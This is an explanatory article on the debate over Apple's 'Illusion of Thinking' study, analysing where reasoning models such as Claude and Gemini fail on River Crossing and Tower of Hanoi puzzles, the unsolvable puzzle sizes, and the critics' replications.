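In River Crossing with three pairs, Claude's answers typically stayed legal only until about the fourth crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, it often first failed at around move 100 of 1,023. For eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues put the typical first failure at about move 40 in their reply to critics and about move 50 in their failure analysis.

The position of the first error varies irregularly as the puzzle grows. Models sometimes got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. This is odd because the shortest solutions to these puzzles begin with the same moves. To move 12 disks to peg 2, the standard algorithm first moves 11 disks to peg 1, which requires first moving 10 disks to peg 2. The 12-disk solution therefore begins with the whole 10-disk solution, which begins with the 8-disk solution. A model that followed the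 algorithm would write the same first 100 moves in all three cases.

Shojaee and colleagues infer that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently at different puzzle sizes. A tendency to avoid writing out long lists of moves might explain early errors with 12 disks, but not why the first error came later with ten disks than with eight. These error positions are only roughly typical, though, and the reasoning models' first errors varied widely in position. On average, the reasoning models got further than the standard models before their first error, but at sizes past the point of collapse the standard models occasionally got further.

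### Familiarity and search

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing with more than two pairs is rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen or memorised it, but they did not test this.

Chan's *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025) disputes the premise. River Crossing is an old puzzle about jealous husbands and their wives, recast with agents and actors. Chan quickly found many solutions for three pairs online, including on Wikipedia, and suggested that Claude's failure might even be a sign that it was trying to solve the puzzle instead of reciting an answer.

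But Chan also noticed that models seem to do much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt calls it "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", which is a closely related puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes answered correctly even when their thinking had failed to reach the solution, which Chan took as a sign of memorisation, though Chan gave no counts. If the observation holds, it supports a modified version of Apple's explanation, in which solutions are common in the training data but uncommon in the wording about actors and agents.

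Lawsen instead attributed the gap to how hard it is to choose a move in each puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm determines every move. In River Crossing, according to Lawsen, each step has more than four options, and the solver has to search for a sequence that works. A model could therefore make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail within five in River Crossing. Chan gave the same explanation.

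Lawsen also labelled River Crossing "NP-hard", meaning roughly that no known method solves every case quickly as the puzzle grows. Chan doubted that the label applies to this version of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such comparisons concern large puzzles, whereas the models already fail at three pairs. They wrote that the search space at that size is vastly smaller than for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

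*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) correctly counts 3^N positions in the Tower of Hanoi and 2^(2N+1) in River Crossing, where each person and the boat can be on either bank. That makes 6,561 positions for eight disks and 128 for three pairs, but the safety rule excludes most of the 128. If the agents are split between the banks, every actor must be with their own agent, which allows six arrangements. If all three agents are on one bank, the actors can be anywhere, which allows 16 more. With the boat on either side, at most 44 positions remain.

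However, the size of the search space matters only to a solver that has to search. The models had apparently learned the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so they could ignore nearly all of the 6,561 positions. In River Crossing, they had to search unless the puzzle was already familiar. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because familiarity with a puzzle makes search unnecessary.

The search is also awkward despite its small size, because with three pairs and a boat for two, every solution must send a complete pair back to the starting bank, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. In the 11-move solution, this happens on the sixth crossing. But Claude typically failed earlier, at about the fourth, by making an illegal move. A solver that only lacked a good plan could have kept making legal crossings without getting closer to a solution.

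### Misapplying the safety rule

The appendix to Apple's paper includes a sample of Claude's thinking on River Crossing with only two pairs, which takes hardly any search. Claude writes out the safety rule correctly (actor a1 cannot be with agent A2 unless agent A1 is also there) but then applies it wrongly in both directions.

In one attempt, a1 and A1 cross and A1 comes back. This is a correct start. It leaves a2, A2 and A1 on the left bank, which is allowed because a2 is with their own agent. Claude wrongly writes that a2 is there without A2 and abandons the attempt. It later makes the same two moves, accepts them, and continues to a wrong answer. The table compares that answer with a correct solution.

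| Crossing | Direction | Correct solution | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left to right | a1, A1 | a1, A1 |
| 2 | right to left | A1 | A1 |
| 3 | left to right | A1, A2 | a2, A2 |
| 4 | right to left | A2 | A2 |
| 5 | left to right | a2, A2 | A1, A2 |

Claude's solution has the right five boatloads, but with the third and fifth swapped. Its third crossing puts a1 on the right bank with A2 while A1 is still on the left, which breaks the rule. (The paper's annotation places the violation on the left bank, but Claude's list of positions puts it on the right.) Claude misses the violation and says the solution is correct.

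The prompt includes a list of moves for two actors and two agents as an example of the required format, and that list is a valid solution. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 in it gives the correct solution in the table. So Claude failed a puzzle whose solution was in the prompt, much as the models failed the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the algorithm.

Shojaee and colleagues present the sample as a failure to understand and verify constraints. They chose this single example, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen. But it suggests why the model might fail even when the search is small. Each option it considers is another chance to reject a correct path because of a violation that isn't there, or to accept a wrong path because it missed a real one. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that follows the algorithm never has to choose between candidate moves, so it depends less on such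 checks.

### The cases with no solution

Critics found a more basic flaw in the larger River Crossing puzzles. Apple used a three-person boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, but puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with a boat that size. The simulator scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen compared this to penalising a program for correctly reporting that a problem cannot be solved, though the comment gives no examples of models recognising that these puzzles were impossible.

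A later study, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), generated its own River Crossing puzzles and confirmed the limits on solvability. It found no solutions for more than three pairs with a two-person boat, or for more than five pairs with a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, every size tested, up to ten pairs, was solvable.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised paper, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. In their reply, they write that the best boat size changes to four at six pairs, which makes the puzzle "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities", but they do not quite admit that the puzzles were impossible. They add that the models mostly collapse from three pairs onwards.

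The flaw invalidates the results beyond five pairs, where a score of zero doesn't measure a model's ability. The failure at three pairs still counts, because that puzzle does have a solution with a two-person boat.

### A replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro

Critics had contested the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing puzzles most. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Apple's prompts with small changes and running each configuration ten times.

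A follow-up study tested the Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks and asked for only a fixed number of moves at a time. Each new prompt started where the previous answer had ended, so no single answer had to be long. The Decoder reported that the model did reasonably well up to seven disks but collapsed from eight, about where Apple's models had failed. A second version, in which two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

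Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that output length was not the main difficulty. Their test is evidence against the idea that models fail only because they run out of space or refuse to write a long list. It does not rule out accumulated errors, because one mistake in any of the short answers still makes the whole attempt fail. Pushkin and Abbé got better results with one model call per move, but they supplied the optimal strategy in every prompt.

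For River Crossing, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, with two to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people. A boat for two can carry at most three pairs across, and Gemini handled these cases easily, including the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, so not all reasoning models of the time shared that failure. Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often with four and five pairs and a boat for three, especially with five pairs.

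The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four allows a simple solution. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the safety rule is always satisfied. For N pairs this takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. The model has to find the pattern and repeat it, keeping track of little except which pairs are still waiting. No such pattern works with a boat for three, because two pairs do not fit.

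Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the five-pair case to its small number of valid solutions. They place it at a boundary between small puzzles with intuitive solutions and larger ones, also with a boat for three, that have many more solutions. The claim about larger puzzles cannot be right, since by their own criterion those puzzles have no solution. Their results still fit Lawsen's explanation well. Gemini could write about 200 correct moves when a simple rule determined them, but it struggled with much shorter solutions that it had to search for. The Tower of Hanoi is the exception. A simple rule determines its moves too, but the model also has to track a position that changes with every move, and Gemini failed at eight disks.

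Newer models also do better on some puzzles than on others. Utsho and colleagues tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy fell sharply once puzzles passed a certain size, which varied by puzzle, and doing better on one kind of puzzle did not mean doing better on the others.

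### The puzzles without a supplied algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues supplied an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping but not for River Crossing or Blocks World, where the models may not have known one and where it might have helped most.

River Crossing with three pairs would have been a useful test. The solution is short enough that neither the token limit nor reluctance should matter much, and a prompt could describe the order of the crossings in general terms, including when a pair has to return. If Claude had then solved the puzzle, its original failure would have been in planning. If it had still made illegal crossings, as it did with two pairs and a worked solution in the prompt, that would have been much better evidence of a weakness in execution than the Tower of Hanoi result.
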